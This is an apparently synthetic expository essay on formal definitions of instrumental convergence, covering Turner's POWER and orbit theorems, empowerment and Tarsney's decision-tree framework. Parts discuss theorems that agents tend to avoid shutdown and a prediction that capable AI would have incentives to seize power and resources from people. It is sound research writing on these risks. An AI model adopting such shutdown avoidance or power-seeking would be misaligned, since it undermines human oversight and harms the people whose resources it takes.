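# Defining instrumental convergence without reference to one agent's situation

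## What the problem asks

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different aims have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate goals. For example, someone who wants to cure a disease and someone who wants to win an election both have a use for money and for staying alive. An agent's *final goal* is what it values for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because that helps to achieve something else. This distinction draws on the ordinary idea of instrumental rationality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* explains as adopting suitable means to one's ends.

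Writers on artificial intelligence made the claim prominent. They are interested in it because it might let them guess some of what a future system will do, even if nobody knows what it will finally want. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He argued that goal-seeking systems will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves. Self-improving systems, he thought, will tend to clarify their goals, write them down as numerical utility functions, and guard both those functions and the instruments that measure success. They will also tend to protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. The argument about resources is the simplest. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro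 (2013) wrote that most goals require physical and computational resources, and that having more of them usually makes a better outcome possible.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls an instrumental value convergent if its "attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" and this holds "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such values. His candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He credits Omohundro with the idea but dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. He notes that filing taxes may be a fairly convergent instrumental goal, but nobody would say that people have a drive to do it.

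The thesis involves an inference from one claim to another, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. Goal Realization is the claim that certain values would help to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those values. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Formal accounts mostly close the gap between the two claims by assuming that each agent maximises a single utility function covering everything it cares about.

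Bostrom's wording also covers both a range of goals and a range of situations, and he considers how an agent's situation affects what is useful to it. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for its own intelligence. He illustrates this with the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain. An agent that arrives after its competitors have secured all the resources within reach may have nothing left to colonise.

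Later authors have not always kept both the range of goals and the range of situations. Of the restatements that Thorstad collects, Leonard Dung's mentions both, while those of Adam Bales and colleagues and of Richard Ngo and Bales mention only goals. Most of the mathematics also varies the goals and holds the situation fixed. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, whose model underlies most later theorems on the subject, consider someone who knows the environment in which a system will operate but not what the system will try to maximise. Their measure of a state, POWER, is how well an optimal agent can do from that state, averaged over possible goals. The philosopher Gallow likewise treats an unknown agent's desires as a random draw from all possible desires.

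### Expected utility, decision trees and Markov decision processes

To see what goes wrong when the situation moves as well, one needs a few standard definitions.

An *outcome* is a way things can turn out. A *lottery* $l$ assigns a probability $l(o)$ to each outcome $o$, and a *utility function* $u$ assigns each outcome a number that says how much the agent values it. The *expected utility* of the lottery weights each utility by its probability and adds them up:

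$$u(l) = \sum_{o} l(o)\,u(o).$$

An expected utility maximiser picks a lottery that maximises this sum. This assumes something about how the agent reasons from ends to means. As Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, it doesn't restrict the ends, since the agent can rank the outcomes in any order.

A *decision tree* is a finite diagram with two kinds of branching point. At a choice node the agent decides which branch to take, and at a chance node each branch has a fixed probability. Every path ends in an outcome. A *strategy* specifies what the agent does at each choice node (it may randomise), so that a tree and a strategy together determine a lottery over outcomes. The lotteries that the agent can still bring about from a given node make up its *option set* there. If $\mathcal{L}(t)$ is the option set at the start of a tree $t$, then $t$ is worth

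$$u(t) = \max_{l \in \mathcal{L}(t)} u(l)$$

to a maximiser who expects to go on maximising. At a choice node, each branch leads to a smaller tree, and the agent takes the branch whose tree is worth most. It makes no difference to the value of a branch what the other branches are or how the agent got to the node.

A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, has states in place of nodes, and the agent can return to them. In each state $s$ the agent chooses an action $a$, and a transition function gives the probability of each next state. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to every state, and a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 says how much a reward loses with each step of delay. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and its value from a starting state is the expected sum

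$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots\right].$$

An optimal policy maximizes the sum of discounted rewards. According to Tarsney, an agent in an MDP follows an infinite path through finitely many states and adds up discounted rewards, whereas an agent in a tree reaches a final outcome and can have any utility function over outcomes.

### Going right and keeping more options

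An agent at a start state has two actions. Going left leads to outcome *a*. Going right leads to a junction, where the agent can choose between *b* and *c*. We don't know what the agent wants, so suppose the utilities of the three outcomes are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Going right is better whenever the larger of $u(b)$ and $u(c)$ exceeds $u(a)$. Ties have probability zero, and by symmetry each outcome is equally likely to have the highest utility, so going right is better with probability 2/3.

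Turner and colleagues also get 2/3 in their main example, a small environment with a left side and a right side, but their number measures something different. It is the expected value of the larger of two draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, where a single draw has an expected value of 1/2. It measures how well off an agent with two options can expect to be, and it depends on the distribution. The 2/3 in the present example is how often going right is the better choice, which is the same for every continuous distribution.

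As an MDP the example needs a little more. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be states that the agent never leaves once it arrives, and give the junction *j* a reward of its own. After division by a common factor, going left is worth $R(a)$ and going right is worth

$$(1-\gamma)\,R(j) + \gamma \max\{R(b), R(c)\}.$$

For a patient agent, with $\gamma$ close to 1, the reward at the junction hardly matters, and going right is better with probability close to 2/3. With $\gamma$ close to 0, almost only the next state matters, so the agent compares $R(a)$ with $R(j)$. If all the rewards are independent draws from one distribution, going right is then better about half the time. Turner and colleagues observe the same thing about their own environment. So "go right" is a convergent instrumental goal here for patient agents at least, and the tree, which has no rewards along the way, gives the same answer as for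 a patient agent.

In a second start state, the junction lies to the agent's left and the single outcome *a* lies to the right. Going right is better there with probability 1/3. For someone who thinks the two start states are equally likely, "go right" wins half the time overall and has no advantage over "go left". "Keep more options" still wins with probability 2/3 from either start state.

This fits Bostrom's remark that we can predict an agent's pursuit of convergent values but not its specific actions. But "keep more options" still needs a general definition. Counting options works in the example because the example is simple. If one side offers $n$ outcomes and the other side $m$ different ones, with utilities drawn as before, then the side with $n$ contains the best outcome with probability $n/(n+m)$. Real choices involve chance, and then counting is misleading. Suppose the right-hand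 side of the junction offers two gambles, a 50:50 chance of *b* or *c* and a 51:49 chance of *b* or *c*, while the other side offers one option. With uniform utilities, the right-hand side contains the best option barely more than half the time, because the two gambles are nearly the same.

Some definitions also apply everywhere but are useless. One could define the convergent strategy as "right at the first start state, left at the second", and extend the list whenever a new position turns up. Each entry would be correct, but the list wouldn't show what the entries have in common. One could also define it as whatever has the highest expected utility. That holds in every position and for every goal, but nobody can apply it without knowing the goal. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article on a wiki about AI safety, has a condition that excludes the list. It calls a class of strategies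 convergent if the class contains the best strategies for most goals and there is a *simple* way to tell which strategies belong to it. The condition is informal, but something like it seems necessary. A useful definition has to describe an instrumental goal without naming the agent's final goal or its circumstances.

The problem does not seem to have a settled name. In June 2025, Tarsney noted that, "a bit surprisingly", there was not yet a satisfactory general formalisation of the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, nor a formal argument for it. He finds the earlier theorems limited because they assume a good deal about the agent's goals, in particular that it maximises a discounted sum of rewards, and about its situation. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, for instance, place their agent in a world divided into discrete regions, with particular rules for how resources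 allotted to the regions produce new resources. Tarsney's definitions cover all finite decision trees that end in a given set of outcomes.

No later paper appears to claim a fully general definition. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) comes closest to the question. It uses active inference, an approach that derives an agent's behaviour from minimising a loss function, and classifies resource acquisition under "empowerment", roughly an agent's access to many future states. It reports no instrumental goal that the approach could not describe. But it acknowledges that there is no precise list of such goals, and that defining them may be a further problem for the theory of agents. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about human override of AI systems, assumes Bostrom's statement and builds on it.

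### Four things a definition may depend on

It helps to start from a definition that makes no attempt at generality. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) measures what a policy $\pi$ is worth to one agent by

$$V_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi \mid h) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mathcal{M}}\left[\,U \mid h\,\right].$$

Here $h$ is the history of the agent's interaction with its environment so far, $\mathcal{M}$ is a model of that environment, and $U$ assigns a value to each possible course of events. One action is a better means than another if it has a higher $V$, assuming the agent follows the same rule after either action.

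This formula depends on four choices: a goal, a position, an agent boundary and an outcome description. The goal is $U$. The position is the history, together with the actions available after it and what they lead to. The split between a policy and a model presupposes an agent boundary, and $U$ requires an outcome description so that it has something to assign values to. A definition of instrumental *convergence* can hold each of these fixed, average over the possibilities with some set of weights, or require the result to hold for all of them. For any proposed definition, one can check which treatment each of the four receives.

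Which way an agent should go depends on its goal. An agent that values only *a* should go left at the first start state, however many outcomes lie to the right. Every account of convergence therefore considers many goals at once, and exceptions remain. In Arbital's example, superconducting cables may be an excellent way to move energy for almost any purpose, but not for someone whose purpose is to make paperclips without superconductors. Saying that right is better for *most* goals requires a *measure*, a rule that assigns weights to goals. The figure of 2/3 came from drawing each outcome's utility independently. If *b* and *c* always had the same utility, going right would be better only half the time. So an account that doesn't refer to a particular goal can still depend on how goals are weighted.

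An agent's position includes its state, the actions available to it, and the results of those actions. In an example from Arbital, a traveller can get to San Francisco by paying one seller $20,000 for a plane ticket. The purchase achieves the goal and, compared with staying at home, might serve many other goals as well, but it stops looking like a good strategy once someone else offers a ticket for $400. A definition is *position-independent* if it applies unchanged whatever state the agent is in and whatever actions it has. Such a definition can still give different advice in different positions. For example, "keep more options" rightly recommends going right at one start state and left at another.

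**The agent boundary.** The example assumed that the agent who goes right also chooses at the junction. If a coin decides between *b* and *c* instead, the possible outcomes are the same, but going right now yields a lottery rather than a choice. With uniform utilities, going right is then better half the time rather than 2/3 of the time, so it no longer has an advantage. The result therefore depends on whether the mechanism at the junction belongs to the agent or to the environment. In an MDP or a decision tree, the modeller settles this in advance, but it is less clear how to settle it for a physical system. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts Alexei, who stands outside his environment and can poke it to see what happens, with Emmy, whose environment contains her. Emmy's action is itself a fact about that environment, and since she will only ever take one action, it is not obvious what it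 means for her to choose one that is better than the others. A definition on which survival is convergent also has to specify what survives, and Bostrom describes a case where this is difficult. Software agents might copy themselves, swap memories and download skills until a population of them resembled a "functional soup", and he suggests that for some purposes we might then have to tell agents apart by their final values.

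Somebody also has to decide which differences between outcomes count. If *b* and *c* differ only in the colour of the door through which the agent leaves, one may prefer to treat them as a single outcome, in which case going right wins half the time. Splitting *b* into two outcomes with their own utilities would instead raise the figure to 3/4, with no change in the physical layout. In an MDP with rewards on states, the list of states determines which differences count, because two situations that fall under one state must receive the same reward. In a decision tree, the set of final outcomes determines this. The choice also affects which abilities an agent can have. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and he grants that, arguably, no agent could have it if outcomes are individuated finely enough.

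## Power measured from a state in a known environment

Of the four dependences, the one on position may not look like a defect. What an action leads to depends on where the agent is and how its environment works, so perhaps a claim that some action serves most goals should name both. Turner and colleagues build this into their vocabulary by applying the term "convergently instrumental" to actions. Actions belong to particular states of particular environments, so on their account instrumental convergence is a relation between a range of goals and a given environment. Similarly, the word "nearby" means the same thing everywhere, but a shop can only be nearby relative to some place.

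The best argument for this view is that it yields theorems. Once the modeller fixes the environment, "most goals favour going right" becomes a precise claim about a finite diagram, which one can prove or refute with a counterexample. But the modeller has to know a good deal about the environment before learning anything this way.

### How POWER is defined

Start with an MDP whose rewards are missing. The states, the actions and the transition probabilities are known, and the reward function $R$ is a random draw from some distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Write $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ for the optimal value of state $s$, which is the largest expected sum of discounted rewards that any policy can get from there. Turner and colleagues then define

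$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

The formula averages the optimal value over reward functions, with two corrections. First, it subtracts $R(s)$, because the agent receives that reward just for starting in $s$, without controlling anything. Second, it multiplies by the factor in front, because the sum would otherwise grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If the agent receives the same reward $r$ at every later step, the result is exactly $r$, so POWER is on the scale of a single reward.

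In the left/right example, let the rewards be independent and uniform between 0 and 1. An agent at the dead end *a* stays there for ever, and

$$V^*_R(a,\gamma) - R(a) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}R(a), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{POWER}(a,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}[R(a)] = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

At the junction *j* the agent moves to whichever of *b* and *c* has the higher reward and stays there, which gives

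$$\text{POWER}(j,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\{R(b),R(c)\}\right] = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

These are the values in the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and here they also hold for every other $\gamma$. At the start state, however, POWER depends on the discount rate. It is the expected value of the larger of $R(a)$ and $(1-\gamma)R(j) + \gamma\max\{R(b),R(c)\}$. This tends to 3/4 as $\gamma$ approaches 1, when the agent in effect picks the best of three rewards, and to 2/3 as $\gamma$ approaches 0, when it picks the better of the next two states.

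One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. Going right therefore seeks more POWER than going left, even though both moves lower the patient agent's POWER. It falls from 3/4 to 2/3 if the agent goes right and to 1/2 if it goes left.

The measure fits some ordinary uses of the word "power" better than others. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one certain step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$, which is close to zero for a patient agent. So a patient agent that can pick up a coin and put it down again has about the same POWER whether or not it is holding the coin. Permanently losing the ability to pick up the coin would lower its POWER.

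POWER also assumes an agent who knows the environment and plans perfectly. For any given person, there is a policy that buys the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that this person has the power to win the lottery. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues replace the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows. They imagine a state with two easy exits and another with three, of which two are hidden among an astronomical number of useless actions. With uniform rewards, the second state has more POWER in the original sense, 3/4 against 2/3. Under the revised measure, its POWER is only 1/2 for an agent who will never find the hidden exits. The revised measure is more realistic, but it depends on more of one agent's situation, since it includes what the agent has learned.

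### Orbits and the symmetry theorem

The figures of 1/2 and 2/3 depend on the distribution. If $\mathcal{D}$ always puts a reward of 1 on *a* and 0 everywhere else, the dead end has a POWER of 1 and the junction has a POWER of 0. Anyone claiming that the junction really offers more needs a way to compare the two states that doesn't depend on one favoured distribution.

Turner and colleagues compare each reward function with its rearrangements. The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all reward functions obtained by permuting which state gets which reward. If we permute the rewards 10, 5 and 0 among only the three final states, which are all that a patient agent cares about, the orbit has six members.

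| $R(a)$ | $R(b)$ | $R(c)$ | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | right |

Going right is optimal for four of the six reward functions. Any other three distinct numbers would give the same table, so the result holds in every such orbit, with no assumption about how likely each orbit is. Distributions over reward functions also have orbits. In the theorems, a claim holds for "most" distributions if, in every orbit, at least as many members count for it as against it. A distribution that draws each state's reward independently from the same source doesn't change when the states are permuted, so its orbit has one member and the "most" claim becomes an ordinary inequality between probabilities.

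The main theorem in the paper's 2021 version concerns agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. A policy's *recurrent state distribution* lists the fraction of time it spends in each state in the long run, and its average reward is the sum of the states' rewards weighted by these fractions. From the example's start state, the agent can bring about three distributions that matter: always at *a*, always at *b* and always at *c*.

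Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of recurrent state distributions that the agent can bring about from $s$. The theorem requires a permutation $\phi$ that exchanges states in pairs and turns every member of $D'$ into a member of $D$, so that $D$ "contains a copy" of $D'$. It also requires that any other recurrent state distribution that is uniquely best for some reward function share no state with a member of $D$ or $D'$. Given both conditions, in every orbit at least as many members favour $D$ as favour $D'$. If $D$ also has a member outside the copy that is uniquely best for some reward function, then in at least one orbit more members favour $D$ than favour $D'$.

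The proof is a matter of pairing reward functions off. Let $M(D,R)$ be the best average reward available in $D$ under $R$, and suppose that $R$ favours the smaller set, so $M(D',R) > M(D,R)$. Now exchange the rewards according to $\phi$. Each member of $D'$ has an image in $D$, and under the new rewards the image earns what the original earned before. The members of $D'$ now earn what their images used to earn. Therefore

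$$M(D,\phi R) \;\ge\; M(D',R) \;>\; M(D,R) \;\ge\; M(D',\phi R),$$

and $\phi R$ favours the larger set. Different reward functions have different partners, so the ones that favour $D'$ can't outnumber the ones that favour $D$. The condition on outside distributions lets the exchange leave their average rewards alone, so that no third option becomes the best one along the way. In the example, $D$ consists of staying at *b* and staying at *c*, $D'$ consists of staying at *a*, and $\phi$ exchanges *a* with *b*.

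A corollary covers shutdown. If an agent could remain in a state for ever, and can also reach another such state, then at least as many reward functions favour ending up somewhere else as favour ending up in the first state. The agent may still pass through that state, as a robot may cross the middle of a room on its way to other places. The corollary implies only that the agent tends not to settle there. But if the model represents shutdown as a state with no exit, the agent can't pass through it, so an agent that tends to end up elsewhere must tend to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, where going left leads straight to a ghost and other directions lead to thousands of possible endings. Using the game's dynamics but not its scoring, they conclude that most reward functions favour staying alive.

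These results depend heavily on the symmetry condition, which is easily broken. If we replace the two exits at the junction with the gambles from the previous section, a 50:50 and a 51:49 chance of *b* or *c*, the theorem doesn't apply, because no permutation of states turns "certainly *a*" into either gamble. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness in an environment makes the condition hard to meet, and they hope for a version of the theorem that covers "almost similar" sets.

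A companion result for agents that discount the future holds at every discount rate, but it needs a stricter symmetry. Everything the agent can do after going left, step by step, must have a copy among the things it can do after going right. The left/right example fails this test because *a* is one step from the start while *b* and *c* are two steps away. Adding an empty corridor with its own reward between the start and *a* makes the example pass, because one can then swap the corridor with the junction and *a* with *b*. Whether the result applies therefore depends on a detail of the floor plan that has little to do with what anyone would call power.

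Moving towards more POWER is not always optimal for most goals, so it can't serve as a general rule, even though such a rule would apply from any position and mention no particular goal. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3, for a patient agent with uniform rewards. Going north is optimal with probability only 1/3, against 2/3 for north-east. Every long-run outcome available from the north-eastern state is also available from the northern one, but for most reward functions going north first is a detour. POWER averages how much an agent could get, so it can be high because of a few goals that gain a lot, whereas the probability of being optimal depends on how many goals an action is best for.

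I think this counterexample is a better reason for the relational view than the theorems are. It means that the POWER formula, though it applies to any finite MDP, isn't yet a general account of what is convergent. To infer that most goals favour going to a state because it has more POWER, one also has to check that the environment has the right structure, for instance a fork whose branches lead to separate sets of outcomes.

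### Decision rules that need not maximise

The theorems so far describe agents that choose optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removes that assumption. It considers any rule that takes a parameter $\theta$, such as a utility function, and returns the probability of choosing an outcome from a given set. Let $A$ contain the outcome *a*, let $B$ contain *b* and *c*, and let $f(B\mid\theta)$ be the probability that the rule selects an outcome in $B$.

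The rule is *retargetable* from $A$ to $B$ if there is a permutation $\phi$ such that, whenever $\theta$ makes $A$ more likely than $B$, the permuted parameter $\phi\theta$ makes $B$ more likely than $A$. The stronger version requires $n$ such permutations, all of them yielding admissible parameters and none of them producing the same parameter twice. The theorem then states that in every orbit

$$\#\{\theta' : f(B\mid\theta') > f(A\mid\theta')\} \;\ge\; n\cdot\#\{\theta' : f(B\mid\theta') < f(A\mid\theta')\}.$$

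The argument pairs parameters as before, except that each parameter favouring $A$ now has $n$ partners. For a utility maximiser in the example, there are two permutations, one exchanging *a* with *b* and one exchanging *a* with *c*, which gives the two-to-one ratio in the table. The first paper conjectured that larger sets of options would produce proportionally stronger tendencies, and Turner and Tadepalli prove this. If one direction offers 500 copies of what the other offers, the first direction is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions.

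A satisficer, which picks at random among the outcomes it finds good enough, also qualifies. Suppose its threshold is 3 and the utilities are again 10, 5 and 0. If *a* has utility 0, only *b* and *c* are acceptable, so the agent always goes right. If *a* has utility 5 or 10, then *a* and exactly one of the other outcomes are acceptable, so it goes right half the time. The agent is therefore more likely to go right under two of the six permutations, equally likely to go either way under the other four, and more likely to go left under none. A "stubborn" rule that always picks *a* doesn't qualify, because permuting the utilities never changes what it does.

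Turner and Tadepalli show that the same holds for agents that are more likely to choose outcomes with higher utility, for agents that draw a few options at random and take the best, and for agents that *minimise* utility. It even holds for a rule that picks a final outcome at random regardless of its parameter, because two of the three outcomes lie to the right.

The theorem covers both the random chooser and the minimiser, though the random chooser doesn't go right in order to get anything, and going right doesn't serve the minimiser's utility function. It shows that more of the outcomes a rule could select lie on one side. This amounts to instrumental convergence only if the rule selects outcomes because the agent values them, which is an extra assumption about the agent. Thorstad argues further that neither this theorem nor the earlier ones establish a thesis strong enough to support the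 fear of catastrophe. A later section covers the separate question of whether training produces retargetable systems.

The result also depends on whether the rule chooses between actions or outcomes, even when the environment and the state are the same. An agent that picks its final outcome at random goes right 2/3 of the time, but an agent that tosses a coin at each choice goes right half the time. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a randomly chosen destination and turning the steering wheel at random. They also give an example from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge in which the tendency reverses. The player has five actions and will die unless it begins by going down. A rule that puts rewards on the first action will tend to choose one of the other four. A rule that puts rewards on the later consequences will tend to go down, because most of those consequences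 are available only to a living player.

### Empowerment, a measure without goals

POWER averages over goals, but an older measure of control doesn't use goals at all. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv sought a single quantity that could guide the behaviour of any organism. They observed that sugar gives a bacterium more options, as rank does for a chimpanzee and money for a person. These examples look much like a list of convergent instrumental goals. They didn't want to just count available actions, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have several results.

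They treat acting as sending a message. The agent performs a sequence of $n$ actions, $A^n$, and later reads its sensor, $Y_{t+n}$. The *mutual information* between the two measures, in bits, how much the reading reveals about which actions the agent performed:

$$I(A^n;Y_{t+n}) = \sum_{a,y} p(a)\,p(y\mid a)\,\log_2\frac{p(y\mid a)}{\sum_{a'}p(a')\,p(y\mid a')}.$$

*Empowerment* is the largest value that this can take over all ways of choosing the actions:

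$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n;Y_{t+n}).$$

Information theorists call this maximum the capacity of the channel from actions to sensor readings. The distribution $p$ that achieves it is used to measure the channel. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) note in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject, that $p$ differs from how an agent seeking empowerment would behave.

Suppose the agent in the left/right example senses exactly which state it is in. If it chooses *b* at the junction with probability $q$, the mutual information is $-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$. This is largest at $q=1/2$, so the agent's one-step empowerment at the junction is 1 bit. At *a*, every action leads back to *a*, so the sensor reading does not depend on the action and empowerment is 0 bits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) states the general rule that empowerment is zero bits with no control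 and $\log_2 N$ bits with perfect control over $N$ distinguishable states.

Empowerment deals well with the near-identical gambles that cause trouble for counting and for the symmetry theorem. If the junction offers only the 50:50 and the 51:49 gamble, the agent has two options, but its empowerment is about 0.00007 bits because the outcome gives almost no information about which one it took. If a coin flip decides at the junction instead of the agent, empowerment there is 0 bits. In these cases, empowerment measures how much difference the agent's choice makes, without assuming any symmetry.

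Empowerment still requires choosing a horizon $n$. At the start state, empowerment over one step is 1 bit, the same as at the junction, and over two steps it is $\log_2 3$, about 1.58 bits. Turner and colleagues object to this choice and give an environment where empowerment alternates between even and odd $n$, so it has no limit as $n$ grows. They also compare two environments where the agent can reach equally many final states but has more control over the route in one, and empowerment is the same in both. They grant that measuring information about the whole trajectory might fix this. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a measure of this kind.

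The repair doesn't solve a more basic problem, which is that control isn't always useful. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues imagine a robot that can give a person one of two interfaces for three steps. The first is a board of seven switches. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which makes eight options per step and an empowerment of $3\log_2 8 = 9$ bits. The person might have any of four goals, none of which depends on the switches. The second interface lets the person reach any of the four goals with certainty, but its empowerment is only $\log_2 13$, about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment will therefore choose the switches. With more switches or more steps, the gap in empowerment grows without limit.

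Ruiz-Serra and colleagues contrast empowerment with *individual power*, an earlier measure by Heitzig and Potham that takes a person's goals into account. It aggregates, over candidate goals, how likely the person would be to attain each goal if they pursued it. At the junction, someone who might want *b* or *c* can attain either, so their individual power is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit, the same as the empowerment. For someone who wants only *a*, the junction is useless, though its empowerment is still 1 bit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the two measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments of 50 states each. They ranked the states of each environment by empowerment and by a quantity that rises with individual power, and found an average rank correlation of 0.58. The conditions favoured agreement, since every outcome was somebody's possible goal and no control was wasted.

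Klyubin and colleagues might not regard this as a flaw. They note that if evolution maximised empowerment, an agent that lived in the dark and could produce a flash visible to its own eyes would keep both the eyes and the flash, whether or not they were "useful". But a convergent instrumental goal is supposed to serve most goals, and empowerment is defined without goals, so it can't be used to determine whether something serves most of them. To get from empowerment to instrumental convergence, one has to assume that what the agent can control overlaps with what it is likely to want.

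Empowerment also depends on one agent's situation. Klyubin and colleagues call it "universal" because its formula applies to any agent with sensors and actuators. But computing it requires the channel, which depends on the present condition of everything other than the sensor and the actuator, including, in their model, the agent's own body. It also depends on the sensors. Turning a page with the left hand or the right counts as one action for an agent that sees only the page, but as two for an agent that feels its hands. If the agent at the junction couldn't tell *b* from *c*, its empowerment there would be 0 bits, even if an observer could see that it had a real choice. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a formulation in which a matrix selects the parts of the future state that the agent "seeks to control". Choosing that matrix is close to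 deciding in advance which differences matter, so it brings something like a goal back into a measure meant to do without one.

### The same agent in a different environment

In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. The theorems concern environments with certain symmetries, so they entail this prediction only if the world, as such an AI would find it, is one where taking power from people opens up more outcomes than leaving them alone.

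A thought experiment of Turner's makes the role of that premise clear. Imagine a universe in two halves. You live in one and an AI operates in the other. You may specify the AI's utility function at the beginning, and from then on nothing in either half can affect anything in the other. The AI's utility is a sum of two terms, one for each half:

$$U = U_{\text{yours}} + U_{\text{its own}}.$$

Suppose also that the AI evaluates its actions by their causal effects. Its actions can't change the expected value of the first term, so that term doesn't affect which action it prefers. For any utility function of this form, the AI therefore has no reason to disable you or take your resources. Without the barrier, seizing your resources may become useful to the same AI for most of those utility functions. Both extra assumptions are needed, because if the utilities didn't add up across the halves, your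 half could affect which outcome the AI prefers in its own half, and under some other decision theories the AI might gain from a commitment to harm you even without causal contact.

The scenario refutes any version of the thesis on which power over other agents is convergent in every environment. It is weaker as an argument that convergence has to be relative to an environment. In its own half, the AI can still have good reason to gather energy, avoid breakdowns and keep its options open, but it can no longer affect human beings. Someone who wants a general definition can reply that the AI follows the same instrumental goal in both universes, something like control over whatever it can influence, and that only the application differs. The theorems can't settle this disagreement, because each holds the environment fixed. An orbit only moves rewards among the states of one environment. Moving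 the agent to another environment requires varying the decision problem along with the goal, which is where Tarsney starts.

This approach removes much of the dependence on a particular goal. The orbit theorems don't refer to any one goal, though they count all permutations of a reward function equally, and Turner and colleagues admit that designers may be more likely to specify some permutations than others. Empowerment uses neither goals nor weights on them, so it loses the link to what is useful. POWER, the orbit theorems and empowerment all still depend on the agent's position, since each requires a current state and a known set of possibilities leading out of it. They also depend on where the agent's boundary is drawn, which POWER takes from the division between actions and transition probabilities, and empowerment from the choice of sensors and actuators. Finally, they depend on how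 outcomes are described, either in the list of states whose rewards one permutes or in the resolution of the sensor. The dispute over who gets to choose that description is covered later.

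## Convergence across all decision problems

A definition need not depend on the agent's position if it covers every position at once. In the left/right example, "go right" is good advice at one start state and bad advice at the other. But suppose the positions an agent could move to were ranked so that most goals favour the higher of any two ranked positions. The convergent goal would then be to move up the ranking, which would be correct advice at both start states without mentioning either. Tarsney develops this idea for decision trees.

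He fixes a finite set of at least three outcomes and considers all finite decision trees that end in them. The value $u(t)$ of a tree $t$ to a maximiser depends only on its option set $\mathcal{L}(t)$, so ranking positions amounts to ranking option sets.

With three outcomes, each lottery can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for getting *a*, *b* or *c* for certain, and an option set is a region of the triangle. Since the agent can randomise between its strategies, an option set that contains two lotteries also contains every mixture of them. In the left/right example, the option set after going left is one corner, and the option set after going right is the whole edge between the other two.

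### Random agents and three grades of convergence

Tarsney identifies what most goals favour by asking what an agent would do if its utility function were drawn at random. The randomness represents our ignorance of the agent's goals. He scales utilities to lie between 0 and 1 and puts three conditions on the distribution.

The probability distribution over utility functions must be *symmetric*, meaning that exchanging the utilities of any outcomes leaves the probabilities unchanged. If we know nothing about the agent's goals, we have no reason to expect it to like outcome *a* more than outcome *b*. The distribution must also be *regular*, meaning that every region of utility functions with positive volume has positive probability, so that we don't rule out any kind of goal in advance. Finally, it must be *almost surely non-uniform*, meaning that there is zero probability that the agent is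 indifferent between all outcomes and so in effect has no final goals.

Tarsney deliberately doesn't assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent or uniformly distributed. His conditions allow a distribution on which the agent almost certainly loves every outcome but one, as well as the opposite distribution. A *random agent* is an expected utility maximiser with a utility function drawn in this way. It picks at random between equally good options, and it is certain that its utilities will stay the same and that it will keep maximising expected utility.

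Now give a random agent a choice between two actions, one leading to tree $t_i$ and the other to tree $t_j$, and suppose that some relation ranks $t_i$ above $t_j$. The relation is

- *weakly* convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose $t_i$ as $t_j$,
- *strictly* convergent if it is always more likely to choose $t_i$,
- *absolutely* convergent if it always chooses $t_i$ with probability 1.

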